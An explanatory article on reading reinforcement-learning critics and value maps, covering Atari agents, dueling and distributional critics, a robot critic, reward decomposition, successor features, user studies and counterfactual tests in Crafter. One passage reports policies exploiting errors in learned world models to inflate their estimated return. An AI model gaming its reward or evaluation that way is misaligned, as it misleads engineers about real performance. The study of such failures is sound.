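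Suppose, with invented numbers, that each wave has ten ships and each hit gives a reward of 1. The agent hits a ship every 10 decisions while more than five remain and every 30 decisions after that, because targets are scarcer. A new wave appears as soon as the last ship is gone. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value is 5.9 with ten ships on screen, 3.5 with five, and 5.1 with one.

If the game instead ended after a single wave, these values would be 5.1, 2.2 and 0.7. The last ship gives the same reward in both versions, and the agent shoots equally well. The screen with one ship has a high value in the first version only because more waves follow.

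The picture also places some screens close together although they look quite different. The 2015 paper attributes this to the orange bunkers, the shields at the bottom of the screen, which have little effect on the agent's return near the end of a level. Screens with different bunkers can therefore have similar values.

### Breakout and Pong: values that rise before the reward

In Breakout the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. In Pong two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player wins a point when the opponent misses. The 2015 paper plots the critic's output during play in both games and gives these figures:

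| Game | Moment | Critic's output |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | The agent is clearing the lowest bricks | about 17 |
| Breakout | The ball is about to break through to the top | about 21 |
| Breakout | The ball has broken through | above 23 |
| Pong | The ball is moving toward the agent's paddle | about 0.7 for every action |
| Pong | The agent starts moving its paddle up toward the ball | still high for "up", −0.9 for "down" |
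| Pong | The ball reaches the opponent's edge | close to 1 for every action |

*From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) describes how the Breakout agent learned to dig a tunnel at one end of the wall so that the ball could bounce around the back and knock out bricks from behind. The value rises by about 4 before the ball gets through, but that rise alone doesn't show that the agent wants the tunnel.

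The tunnel itself gives no reward. It helps because the ball then bounces around above the wall and clears many bricks without further help from the paddle. With a discount of 0.99, a steady rate of 17 bricks per 100 decisions gives a value of 17, and a rate of 23 gives a value of 23. Read this way, breaking through is worth about six extra bricks per 100 decisions. The curve can't show whether the agent would still dig if the tunnel no longer led to more cleared bricks. The curve also has a small peak at each brick, much like the peak in Seaquest.

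In Pong, "down" has a value of −0.9 because pressing it at that moment would make the agent miss the ball and lose the point, for a reward of −1. This does not show that the agent dislikes moving down, since "up" would be the losing move if the ball were coming in below the paddle. A moment earlier, every action had a value of about 0.7 because the agent still had time to reach the ball whatever it did next.

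The value of 0.7 also depends on who is playing. In the 2013 tests, DQN won at Pong by 20 points on average, while a player that pressed buttons at random lost by 20.4. The random player usually loses the point when the ball comes toward its paddle, so the same screen would have a much lower value for that player.

A plot of state values would not show the most important moment of this rally. The state value stays high while the agent moves toward the ball, because it is the value of the best action. Only the separate action values show that one wrong press would lower the expected return by about 1.6.

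### Separating the state from the choice

Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a network that handles these two kinds of information separately. After several shared layers, the network splits into two streams. One outputs a single number for the state, and the other outputs a number for each action. A final step combines them into action values:

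$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + \left(A(s,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a'} A(s,a')\right)$$

Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. Without the subtraction, the network could add any constant to $V$ and take it away from every $A$ while leaving $Q$ unchanged, so the output of the value stream would have no definite meaning.

The terms in the formula's parentheses average to zero over the actions, so the value stream outputs the plain average of all the action values, whatever the agent would do. At the fork where turning right is worth 8.1 and turning left is worth 0, the stream outputs 4.05, even if the agent always turns right and its true state value is therefore 8.1. Atari games have between 3 and 18 actions, and in a state where one of 18 moves is worth 10 and the rest are worth 0, a map drawn from this stream would show 0.56. Wang and colleagues also tried subtracting the largest $A$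 instead of the average, which makes the stream output the value of the best action, but they chose the average because it makes training more stable.

"Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning" uses the racing game Enduro to show what its network's value and advantage streams each depend on. For each pixel, the paper calculates how much a stream's output would change if the pixel changed slightly, and shows the result as a red overlay called a saliency map. The value stream is sensitive to the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear, and to the score. The advantage stream responds little to the image when the road ahead is clear, but becomes sensitive to a car immediately in front.

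Distant cars and the score help predict the return, like the distance on the road sign in the autonomous vehicle example, but they matter little to the agent's next move. Someone who saw only the value stream's map might mistakenly think that they guide its steering. Wang and colleagues published these maps for only two moments of play, so the maps illustrate the difference but don't measure how often it occurs.

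After training a standard network on Seaquest, Wang and colleagues found that the average state value across the screens it visited was about 15, while the average gap in value between the best and second-best action was about 0.04. Almost all of the color on a value map of that game would therefore come from features of the situation that the next move barely affects. The dueling network can choose an action using its advantage stream alone.

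The colors in these pictures also need checking, because red has several meanings. In the Space Invaders picture, dark red marks a high value. In the Enduro maps, red marks pixels that affect an output. Wang and colleagues also drew a simple corridor environment in which redder cells give more reward on arrival, so a viewer who took that drawing for a value map would confuse reward with value.

### Distributional critics and the chance behind an average

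All these critics output an average return, which doesn't show how widely the returns vary. In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) trained a critic, C51, that outputs a probability distribution for each action over 51 possible returns evenly spaced from −10 to 10. The usual action value is the average of this distribution.

In the Space Invaders plot, three of the actions would make the agent fire its laser too early and eventually lose the game. The return distributions for those actions put a significant probability on a return of 0. The safe actions have similar distributions, with a slight advantage for moving left. An ordinary critic would give the risky actions a somewhat lower average, which a reader could easily mistake for mild dislike. The distribution shows that they lead to good returns on some runs and to a loss on others.

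A distributional critic would give rooms C and E of the five-room gridworld different distributions, although both have a value of 5. Room E would have a single peak at 5, and room C would have equal peaks at 0 and 10. But the distribution doesn't show whether the randomness comes from the environment or from the policy's own choices. Room D, where the policy often takes a wrong turn, would have 36% of the probability at 10 and 64% at 0, and so would a room with a door that opens on 36% of runs.

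The spread can also come from information the agent lacks. The Atari emulator is deterministic, but exactly when Pong awards a point depends on internal registers that the screen doesn't show. Over five consecutive frames, the plotted distribution has two peaks, one for a point still to come and one for no point. The network's input does not include past rewards, so the distribution still partly predicts the point even after the agent has received it.

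Some of the spread comes from the method. Bellemare and colleagues were surprised that many of the distributions looked like bell curves in a deterministic emulator, and they suspect this happens because each update rounds returns to a fixed grid. *Distributional reinforcement learning with linear function approximation* (2019) also reports bell shapes, sometimes with a separate peak at 0. It tests a variant of the algorithm that can output negative probabilities, which no real chance event can have.

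The grid also limits C51's values to at most 10, so it could not output the values of 17 to 23 that DQN produced in Breakout. Comparing the two critics' values for the same screen would not show which agent expected to do better. The C51 agent chooses actions by their average returns, so it has no built-in preference between room E's sure 5 and room C's coin flip.

### A robot's critic: time left until the task is done

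Value plots are now part of training commercial robots. In November 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence presented $\pi^*_{0.6}$, a vision-language-action model that folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes espresso. Such models take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. The critic is a separate, smaller network.

Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025), a post on the company's website, compares this critic to one for chess that estimates the probability of winning from the current board. The robot's critic predicts the negative of the number of steps left to complete the task. The company says this prediction rises when the robot makes progress and stays flat when it makes little.

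The training rewards explain why. In *π\*0.6*, the conference version of the technical paper, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) give the robot −1 for each step, 0 when it succeeds and a large penalty when it fails. They then scale each task's values by the length of its longest episodes, so that the output lies between −1 and 0.

Suppose the longest episodes of a folding task last 600 seconds. If the robot is certain to succeed and needs another 150 seconds, the value is −0.25. If it then crumples the shirt and needs an extra 60 seconds, the value falls to −0.35. On a task with 1,200-second episodes, the same accident would lower the value by only 0.05. So a bigger drop on one task than on another doesn't mean the robot minds the accident more.

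The paper's plots show events of this kind. In a successful laundry episode, the robot's left arm swings up and crumples the folded shirt, but the robot recovers and folds it. In a failed episode, the robot opens a refrigerator to take out a water filter and tips it over. An earlier version of the paper, *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), colors drops in value red and rises green. The 2026 caption instead describes the red segments as examples of negative advantage.

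These two descriptions differ because the rewards include a penalty for time. The company's post calls the change in value the advantage, but the formula in both papers also adds the rewards received along the way. On the 600-second task, ten seconds of work at the expected pace raise the value by about 0.017, and the time penalty cancels this gain, so the advantage is zero. If the value stays flat for ten seconds, the advantage is about −0.017, so a flat stretch of the curve means that the robot has lost time.

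A single value can also combine slowness and risk. Suppose a failed episode has a value of −1. A robot that is sure to succeed in 240 seconds has a value of −0.4. So does a robot that has an 80% chance of finishing in 150 seconds and a 20% chance of failing, since 0.8 × (−0.25) + 0.2 × (−1) = −0.4. The critic predicts a distribution over 201 possible values, so it could distinguish the two cases, but the team averages the distribution before calculating the advantage.

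A robot's critic value can reflect a human operator's skill as well as the robot's own. The critic first learns from demonstrations that people gave by controlling robots remotely, so at first its output describes how quickly a human operator would finish. As the robot collects experience, the value moves toward a weighted mix of the demonstrations and the robot's own performance. Early in training, a high value for a half-folded shirt could mean that a person would finish folding it quickly, while the robot might still fail.

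Amin and colleagues use the critic to label the training data. If the estimated advantage of a movement is above a threshold, the model receives the text "Advantage: positive" along with that example, and otherwise "Advantage: negative". Corrections by a human operator always get the positive label, whatever the critic's estimate. When the robot is working, the model always receives the positive label and the critic is not running, so the robot in the laundry plot does not use the plotted curve.

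Amin and colleagues say that their plots show the critic correctly identifying mistakes. A few chosen episodes are weak evidence for this, but the training results give it some support. With their training method, the robot more than doubled its successful completions per hour on espresso and varied laundry, and its failure rate fell by about half. However, another method they tried, which used advantages from the same critic, produced much slower policies, so the gains depend on how the training uses the critic as well as on how accurate the critic is.

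*Physical AI*, a survey from October 2026, uses this system as an example of robots that learn in batches from their own experience. It also discusses training robots inside world models, networks that simulate how the environment responds to actions. A policy may exploit errors in such a model and inflate the estimates of its return. A state can then have a high value because the simulated dynamics are wrong, and engineers have to run the physical robot to detect the error.

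## Splitting the critic's number by source of reward

Suppose two screens in a game both have a value of 6. On the first, the agent can expect to gain 9 from coins and lose 3 to damage. On the second, it can expect 6 from coins and no damage. A value map gives both screens the same color, although the first offers more reward from coins and is more dangerous.

Action values have the same problem. Slides on *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) give the example of an engineer who asks why an agent took one action and not another. The only answer available is that the critic predicted 243.7 for the first and 239.3 for the second.

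A critic can keep the sources apart if the reward is itself a sum of parts, as it often is. In Lunar Lander, a standard test in which the agent lands a small spacecraft, the reward combines a bonus for landing, a penalty for crashing, a cost for fuel and several shaping terms. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, train a separate action value for each part. If $c$ stands for a component of the reward, such as coins or damage, then

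$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c^\pi(s,a), \qquad V^\pi(s) = \sum_c V_c^\pi(s)$$

The components add up exactly to the total, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. On the first screen, the coin component is +9 and the damage component is −3, so the total is still 6.

Juozapaitis and colleagues work with agents that choose the action with the highest action value. MacGlashan and colleagues extend the method to actor-critic agents with three changes. The critic network gets one output, or head, for each component of the reward. Each head learns by the usual update, but only from its own component. To train the actor, the algorithm adds the heads up into a single number.

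Researchers tested a split critic on soft actor-critic, an algorithm that gives the agent a bonus for keeping its actions varied. The bonus has its own head in the critic, so an engineer can see how much of a state's value comes from it. A direct implementation performed clearly worse than the ordinary algorithm over eight benchmark tasks. After two corrections to the training procedure, the agent with the split critic did about as well as the ordinary one.

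### Every head has to describe the same policy

The coin head and the damage head only add up to the true value if both forecast what happens under the policy the agent actually follows. An earlier method, the Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), breaks this rule. It updates each head toward

$$r_c + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_c(s',a')$$

so the coin head learns what an agent that cared only about coins would collect, and the damage head learns how much damage an agent that cared only about safety would take. No single agent can usually do both.

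Juozapaitis and colleagues show the result in Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold bars worth 10 and a treasure worth 15 that ends the episode. In the cell directly below the treasure, the HRA agent repeatedly moves right into a wall until time runs out. The gold head gives a high value to bumping the wall because the agent could still fetch the gold afterward, while stepping up to the treasure ends the episode. With a discount of 0.99, the treasure is worth 15 now or 14.85 one step later, so waiting a step loses 0.15 of the treasure's value but adds several points from the gold head. The comparison is the same at every later step, so the agent never collects either prize.

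The remedy is to find the action that is best for the total and use it to update every head:

$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a^+) - Q_c(s,a)\,], \qquad a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_{c} Q_c(s',a')$$

Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that with an exact table of values, this converges to the correct components for the best policy. In Cliffworld, which is small enough to calculate the true components, the network version ended up with almost no error, while HRA's components stayed far off. A Sarsa version also did well, but its heads' values reflect the random moves the agent makes while exploring, as in the cliff walk.

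Separate heads also expose errors that a total would hide. In Lunar Lander, Juozapaitis and colleagues found HRA heads with large positive values for rewards that can only be negative, such as the penalty for high speed. They traced the error to the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights. Early in training it produced small positive values, which later updates amplified. MacGlashan and colleagues saw a milder version of the error, in which the crash head's value wavered around zero after the agent had learned to land. They removed it by forcing that head to stay negative.

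### Comparing two actions component by component

Subtracting one action's values from another's, head by head, shows what the agent would gain and lose by switching. Suppose jumping beats waiting by 5 in coins and 1 in time but is worse by 3 in damage, so it is ahead by 3 overall. When there are many components, Juozapaitis and colleagues list only the smallest set of gains that outweighs all the losses. In this example the coins are enough, since 5 is more than 3.

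Comparing actions this way in Lunar Lander showed that the landing bonus and the crash penalty hardly mattered. Even near the landing pad, where one would expect the risk of a crash to dominate, the shaping rewards for low speed and for being close to the pad decided whether the agent fired its main engine. The agent landed well, but its high values near the pad mostly reflected shaping rewards, so they were not a reliable forecast of safe landings.

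A component can also make up most of a state's value without affecting the agent's choice. If survival contributes 50 whichever way the agent moves, and coins contribute 6 on the left and 2 on the right, the agent goes left for the coins. MacGlashan and colleagues measure a component's influence by removing it from the total and recording how much this changes the direction in which the actor would adjust its action. A component that is large but nearly the same for every action has low influence.

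They applied this to a simulated two-legged robot that walks over obstacles. The reward for forward progress had the largest influence during most of the walk, but the penalty for falling had more when the robot was about to fall into a pit or was stopped by an obstacle. Early in training, the falling penalty dominated throughout, and the robot learned to stand still. Its forward component was close to zero, which showed that the critic expected no progress. When the team started the falling penalty at a hundredth of its normal weight and raised it gradually, the robot walked farther early on. The robot's earlier failure to walk could have been mistaken for a lack of interest in walking.

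### What one component still mixes together

Splitting the value by source does not separate the size of a reward from the chance of getting it or the delay before it arrives. The +9 from coins in the opening example could come from a 0.9 chance of a 10-point coin or a 0.1 chance of a 90-point coin. With a discount factor of 0.99, it could also come from a certain 10-point coin about ten decisions away.

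*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) splits the action value by when the agent expects each reward. Its critic forecasts the reward at each of the coming time steps, so a coin ten steps away looks different from a coin on the next step. Each forecast is still an average, so a likely small coin and an unlikely large one can look the same. A distributional critic like C51 distinguishes those two but doesn't show which source the return came from.

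### Successor features: visits on one side, weights on the other

The formula multiplies expected visits by reward, and the visits can be learned directly. *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (Dayan, 1993) proposed the successor representation, which describes each state by how often the agent will visit every other state from there. Two states are then similar if they lead to similar futures, even if they look nothing alike.

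Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea from states to features, which can be any measurable aspect of a step, such as whether the agent ate cheese on it. They write the expected reward of a step as a list of features $\phi$ multiplied by a list of weights $w$. The value then splits in the same way:

$$V^\pi(s) = \psi^\pi(s) \cdot w, \qquad \psi^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \phi_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

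The successor features $\psi$ are the expected discounted totals of each feature. If each feature is 1 when a particular rewarded event happens and 0 otherwise, $\psi$ is the list of expected visits $N^\pi(s,e)$, and the weights are the rewards $r(e)$.

In the gridworld with five rooms, the features are "ate cheese" and "ate crumbs", with weights 10 and 5. The successor features of rooms A to D are (1, 0), (0.64, 0), (0.5, 0) and (0.36, 0), and those of room E are (0, 1). Rooms A to D differ only in their visits to the cheese. Rooms C and E both have a value of 5, but their successor features differ. The same is true of the two coin screens, which both have a value of 9, if the two sizes of coin are separate features with weights 10 and 90. One screen has successor features of (0.9, 0) and the other has (0, 0.1).

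The visits can be learned with the same methods as values. Barreto and colleagues point out that successor features satisfy a Bellman equation in which the features take the place of rewards. An engineer can train a head that receives 1 whenever the agent eats cheese and 0 otherwise, under the agent's current policy. If a reward component gives the same reward for every event, dividing its value by that reward gives the same number. For example, if each cheese gives a reward of 10, a cheese component of 6.4 is 0.64 visits.

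The visits carry the circumstances but, like a distribution of returns, they don't show whether chance or bad play lowered them.

#### The split depends on the choice of features

Whether the weights reflect only what training rewarded depends on the features. Suppose the engineer uses "reached the door" as the feature in room C instead of "ate cheese". The agent always reaches the door, so the visits are 1, and the best-fitting weight is 5 because the door opens half the time. The bad luck now lowers the weight instead of the visits, and training appears to have rewarded reaching the door with 5 points. In the extreme case, one feature is the reward itself, an example Barreto and colleagues use to show that their formula can represent any reward. The successor feature is then the value and its weight is 1, so nothing has been separated.

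Barreto and colleagues suggest that $w$ could represent an agent's taste, as when water matters more to a thirsty animal, and that a weight could also indicate how available a feature is, as well as how desirable. For a value map, the safe choice is to define a separate feature for each event to which the reward code assigns a reward, and to read the weights from that code.

In *VRAIL*, a small project at the Korean university KAIST, Kim, Jang and Han (2025) fit weights that are easy to confuse with these. Their agent plays Taxi, a gridworld in which it picks up a passenger and drops them off. They approximate the value of each state as a weighted sum of 19 features of that state, such as the taxi's row and column. The largest weight, averaged over ten runs, belongs to the feature for having the passenger in the taxi, and they conclude that the model has identified this as a key subgoal.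 That is a reasonable description of an instrumental value, but the game gives no reward for the pickup itself. The weight is high because the drop-off, which gives a reward of 20, comes next. It would shrink if the route to the destination became longer, so it mixes circumstances with reward, as the value itself does.

#### Changing the weights without retraining

Once the visits are known, multiplying them by different rewards gives the existing policy's value under those rewards, without new training. If the reward for crumbs were 12 instead of 5, room E's value would rise to 12 and exceed room A's.

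However, the answer applies only to the policy that produced the visits. If cheese gave a reward of −10 instead of 10, the multiplication would give room A a value of −10, but an agent retrained under those rewards would avoid the cheese and get 0. MacGlashan and colleagues list this among the limits of their method. Barreto and colleagues partly overcome it by keeping the successor features of several policies. For a new set of weights, their agent calculates the action values of all the stored policies and takes the action with the highest value under any of them. They prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as each stored policy, apart from a loss that depends on the errors in the estimates.

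### The components have to be known in advance

All of these methods need someone to divide the reward into meaningful parts first. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the designer as choosing the parts before the agent starts learning. In *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (Erwig, Fern and colleagues, 2018), programmers mark the reward types in their code. MacGlashan and colleagues chose benchmarks whose reward code already summed several parts, and passed those parts to the critic separately.

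*TalkToAgent* (2025) automates some of this. It gives a language model a description of the system and the Python code of the reward function, and the model rewrites the code to return one named number for each control objective. The method still needs reward code. If the reward comes from a person pressing a button or from a network trained on human ratings, it may have no additive parts.

Some rewards have only one source. In CoinRun, the only reward comes from the coin at the end of the level, so a split critic would have a single head that repeats the original critic. Successor features give slightly more information there, because one can add features for unrewarded events, such as touching an enemy, and learn how often those events occur.

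Even a perfect split describes only the reward given in training, which the trained policy may not pursue. The visits do show where the policy goes, but two agents with different goals can have identical visits, just as they can have identical value maps.

### What people conclude from reward bars

Researchers usually show the components as bars, one per component for each action, and several studies have tested whether these bars help people understand an agent. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) ran a laboratory experiment at Oregon State University with 124 people, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it attacked one of four quarters of the map at each of 14 decision points. One group saw only the game. A second also saw saliency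 maps, a third also saw reward bars for six components such as damage to friendly forts, and a fourth saw both. Before each explanation, the participants predicted which quarter the agent would attack. At the end they wrote descriptions of how it made decisions, which the researchers scored.

People who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). Across all groups, people who saw bars did better than those who didn't (p = 0.012), while the effect of saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086). Of the 46 participants who mentioned that the agent was maximizing its score, 36 had seen the bars.

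The bar for damaging friendly forts was strongly negative even for attacks on enemies, although the trained agent never attacked a friend unless it had no other option. Anderson and colleagues traced this to training with Sarsa, during which random moves had sometimes hit friendly forts. They call the effect paranoia. Only 8 participants noticed it, all of whom had seen the bars, and one wrote that the agent seemed afraid of a map full of friendly forts. The bar was an accurate forecast while the agent was still exploring, but participants watched it after exploration had ended.

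Better descriptions did not reliably lead to better predictions. Accuracy varied greatly between decisions and did not improve over the session. On one decision, every participant who had only the bars guessed wrong. On three others, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. The longer journal version, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020), reports that the combined explanation also took disproportionate mental effort.

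In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested whether people can infer an agent's priorities, which is closer to the question a value map raises. They recruited 164 people online for each of two studies and, after screening, kept 127 for a highway driving game and 159 for Ms. Pac-Man. Participants saw either random moments or moments where the choice of action mattered most, as picked by the HIGHLIGHTS algorithm. Half of the conditions showed short videos, and the other half showed still images with reward bars. For each pair of reward components, participants said which one the agent prioritized or that it was indifferent.

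The bars helped in both games (p between 0.014 and 0.018 on the highway, below 0.001 in Ms. Pac-Man). HIGHLIGHTS without bars helped only in Ms. Pac-Man. Absolute accuracy on the harder cases was modest. One highway agent got a reward of 8 for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping to the right-hand lane:

| What participants saw | Correct comparisons for this agent |
|---|---|
| Random moments, video | 18% |
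| HIGHLIGHTS moments, video | 26% |
| Random moments, reward bars | 44% |
| HIGHLIGHTS moments, reward bars | 55% |

Guessing among the three possible answers would give about 33%, so the groups that watched videos did worse than chance on this agent. For a Ms. Pac-Man agent that put the most value on eating ghosts, no group scored above 31%. People's confidence was barely related to their accuracy. On the highway, people who saw the bars were no more confident than people who didn't.

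The two studies also determine an agent's priorities differently. In the highway study, the correct answer was based on the reward for each event. Septon and colleagues could not use that rule in Ms. Pac-Man, because the agent with unadjusted rewards concentrated on normal pills, which give a reward of 1, rather than power pills, which give 5 but are much rarer in the maze. Instead, they judged what each agent preferred by observing its play and its action values over several full games.

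This again confuses visits with weights. Suppose an agent can expect 40 normal pills and 2 power pills after discounting. Its bars are 40 and 10, yet one power pill adds five times as much to its return as one normal pill. A participant who says that the agent prioritizes normal pills is right about where most of its return comes from, but has learned nothing about which pill it would take if both were one step away. The comparison also favors the bars, because participants who had them saw the same kind of number that the researchers had used to set the correct answers. Septon and colleagues suggest that the method may have been too well suited to the task.

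The bars also needn't match the reward the agent goes on to collect. Septon and colleagues trained the heads with HRA, so each bar estimates what the agent would collect if it pursued that component alone. The bars do show the numbers behind the agent's choices, because it chooses by adding the heads. Their check on the highway compared total reward with and without decomposition, which doesn't test the accuracy of individual bars.

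*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) avoids showing people the answer in this way by asking them to identify an agent's goal. The study paid 100 people in North America and the UK to look at four kinds of explanation for agents with different goals. With one method, DSE, 33 people identified three goals correctly and 11 identified four. With each of the other three methods, between 5 and 9 people identified three or four. One of these, a summary of the reward split by time, had 9. Another was SARFA, which highlights the parts of the input that matter to the network, and its users consistently mistook the agent's goal for a different one.

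## Editing one thing in the state and reading the critic again

Splitting a value by source of reward requires the reward code and a new round of training. To test an existing critic, an engineer can change one feature of a state and read the output again. Suppose the ladder screen in the treasure-hunting game has a value of 8. If erasing the ladder lowers the value to 2, while erasing a cloud leaves it at 8, the critic's value for this screen depends on the ladder but not on the cloud.

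A single edited screen proves little, because anyone can find one screen that behaves as they hoped. A careful test has five steps:

1. Choose the states by a fixed rule, such as every state just before the agent picks up a diamond.
2. Use the rules of the game to predict which version of the state should have the higher value, and write the prediction down.
3. Change one feature and leave everything else as it was.
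4. Run every version through the critic, with its weights frozen.
5. Report the share of states in which the outputs match the prediction.

Naderi, Akherati and Chen apply this procedure to an agent that plays Crafter in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, and call the prediction an "expected ordering". Hafner (2021) describes the game's rules in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*. The player gathers materials, makes tools, eats, drinks, sleeps and fights monsters in a world that is new in every episode. Each of the 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or defeating a zombie, gives a reward of 1 the first time the player manages it in an episode. Each health point lost gives a reward of -0.1, and each point regained gives 0.1.

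The team trained its agent with PPO in Craftax-Classic, a much faster version of the game, written for research by Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (*Craftax*, 2024). The agent receives a list of symbols instead of an image, with entries for the nearby map squares, the inventory and its health. An experimenter can therefore replace one entry without changing the others.

### A full inventory lowers the value

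The critic's output is high at the start of an episode, falls quickly as the agent collects achievements, and stays near zero for most of the rest. To find out what causes the fall, Naderi and colleagues recorded 10,000 episodes. From each episode, they took one state a fifth of the way through and another four fifths of the way through, and swapped their inventories. They predicted that both states would have a lower value with the later inventory than with the earlier one, and this held in 8,906 of the 10,000 pairs. If the swap had moved the output up or down at random, the prediction would have held in at most half of the pairs.

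On a value map, then, an agent with empty hands would be dark red and a well-equipped one would be pale. The agent still works to get the items that lower the value, and it makes an iron pickaxe in about 97% of its episodes, so the paler color doesn't mean that it dislikes tools.

The value drops because each achievement is rewarded only once. Suppose an agent is 10 steps from its first wood, 20 from its first pickaxe and 30 from its first stone, with no other rewards available. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value is 0.90 + 0.82 + 0.74 = 2.46. After making the pickaxe, the agent is better equipped, but only the reward for the stone is left, now 10 steps away, so the value is 0.90.

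The agent has no memory of earlier steps, so the critic has to estimate the remaining reward from the current observation. The inventory is a good guide in normal play, because an agent with a pickaxe has already collected the rewards for the steps needed to get it. After the edit, the agent has a pickaxe without having collected those rewards. If the game really gave a beginner a pickaxe, it could still collect the rewards for a first piece of wood and a first pickaxe, and would reach the stone sooner. The true value would therefore probably rise, but the critic's output would usually fall.

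### Diamonds, iron and ripe plants

An object can also raise the value only when another is present. For example, the agent needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. A critic that had merely linked diamonds with reward would give a higher value to any state with a diamond in view, whatever the agent was carrying.

To separate these possibilities, the team took the state just before the agent's first diamond in each episode where it found one. They built four versions of each state, with both the diamond and the pickaxe, only the diamond, only the pickaxe, and neither. They predicted that the critic would give the version with both the highest value. It did so in 95.6% of the 3,483 states, compared with the 25% expected from random outputs.

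The team left out 21 states in which the agent carried the materials for another iron pickaxe. With the pickaxe removed, the agent would appear still able to earn a reward of 1 for crafting one and another 1 for the diamond, so the edited state might rightly have the higher value.

| What the team changed | Prediction | Number of states | Prediction held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early and late inventories | The late inventory lowers the value in both settings | 10,000 pairs | 89.1% |
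| Diamond and iron pickaxe | The version with both has the highest value of the four | 3,483 | 95.6% |
| Iron and stone pickaxe | The version with both has the highest value of the four | 6,567 | 87.7% |
| Ripe or unripe plant | The ripe plant gives the higher value | 1,883 | 99.3% |
| Water in view, health, thirst | Water adds most when health and drink are both low | 9,473 | 82.3% |
| Cow in view, health, hunger | A cow adds most when health and food are both low | 9,692 | 83.2% |

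The last two rows show most clearly that an object's value depends on the circumstances. The team compared the value with and without water in view, at high and low health and at high and low levels of drink. The game's rules are enough to explain why the agent seems to want water more when it is thirsty. A player with no drink left loses health points and eventually dies, which ends its chance of further rewards, while a player with a full drink level gains almost nothing from a lake.

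The critic's value was 0.652 higher on average when the plant was ripe. Eating a plant for the first time gives a reward of 1, but an unripe plant may ripen later, so making the plant unripe delays the reward and makes it less certain without always removing it.

A high success rate doesn't show that a feature has a large effect, because a prediction about which version the critic values more is correct whether the values differ by 0.5 or 0.0001. The diamond states all come from episodes in which the agent succeeded, with the diamond directly in front of it, so they don't test whether the critic can evaluate a diamond on the far side of a lake.

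The result also depends on what replaces the removed object. To remove a diamond, the team turned every visible diamond into stone, which keeps the square blocked. But the agent can mine stone and use it, so the edit removes one useful thing and adds another. Naderi and colleagues acknowledge that stone is not completely neutral. Repeating the test with other blocks would show how much the choice matters.

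A failed prediction can mislead as well. The agent needs a wood pickaxe to mine stone, and it collects stone in almost every episode. Yet a state with stone and a wood pickaxe usually has a lower value than one with stone and no pickaxe, because the extra item makes the episode look further along. Anyone who ran only this test would wrongly conclude that the network had not learned what the pickaxe is for.

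All of these results come from one network trained from a single random seed. The 10,000 episodes show how consistently this critic responds, but a critic from a second training run might not rely on the inventory in the same way.

### Lava and the "depressed states"

Of the 10,000 episodes, 69.0% ended with the agent in lava. The critic's output in the state just before was negative 71.8% of the time. Naderi and colleagues call states with a negative value "depressed states" and suggest that the agent chooses to end its life because it has nothing left to gain. They compare it with highly successful people who become self-destructive, and they draw on Viktor Frankl's account of how prisoners in concentration camps lost or kept the will to live.

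The reward rules alone explain the behavior. In the version of the game the team used, lava ends the episode without a penalty, while staying alive can reduce the agent's reward. Suppose an agent with full health has run out of water and will lose one health point every 10 steps until it dies at step 90. Each lost point gives a reward of −0.1, for a total of −0.56 after discounting at 0.99. If no other reward is within reach, stepping into lava is better by 0.56.

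The team points out that even a fully recovered injury lowers the discounted return. A point lost now and regained 10 steps later gives −0.1 + 0.09 = −0.01, because the discount shrinks the later gain.

The advantage formula shows how training turns this into a habit. Entering lava gives no reward and leads to no further state, so its action value is exactly 0. Its advantage is therefore

$$A(s, \text{lava}) = 0 - V(s) = -V(s)$$

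Whenever the value of a state beside lava is negative, the step into lava has a positive advantage, and PPO makes that step more likely. If the policy took it every time, the value of the state would rise to 0. A negative output there means the critic predicts some further loss of health, either because the policy doesn't always step in or because the estimate is slightly off.

Two figures from the study fit this account. In 99.2% of the states just before lava, the agent's food, water or energy was at 2 or below, so it was close to losing health. The agent also ended up in lava in 64.2% of the episodes where it had not found a diamond, compared with 78.0% where it had. About 60% of all lava endings happened before the agent had collected the diamond's reward, which doesn't fit the idea of an agent that has achieved everything. A distant and uncertain diamond adds little to a discounted value.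 A 30% chance of reaching one in 100 steps adds only 0.11.

Some of the endings may be accidents, since Crafter's lava is in the mountains, where the diamonds are. The share of negative values would also be more informative with a baseline for comparison. The critic's output stays near zero for most of an episode, so many late states far from lava may have slightly negative values too.

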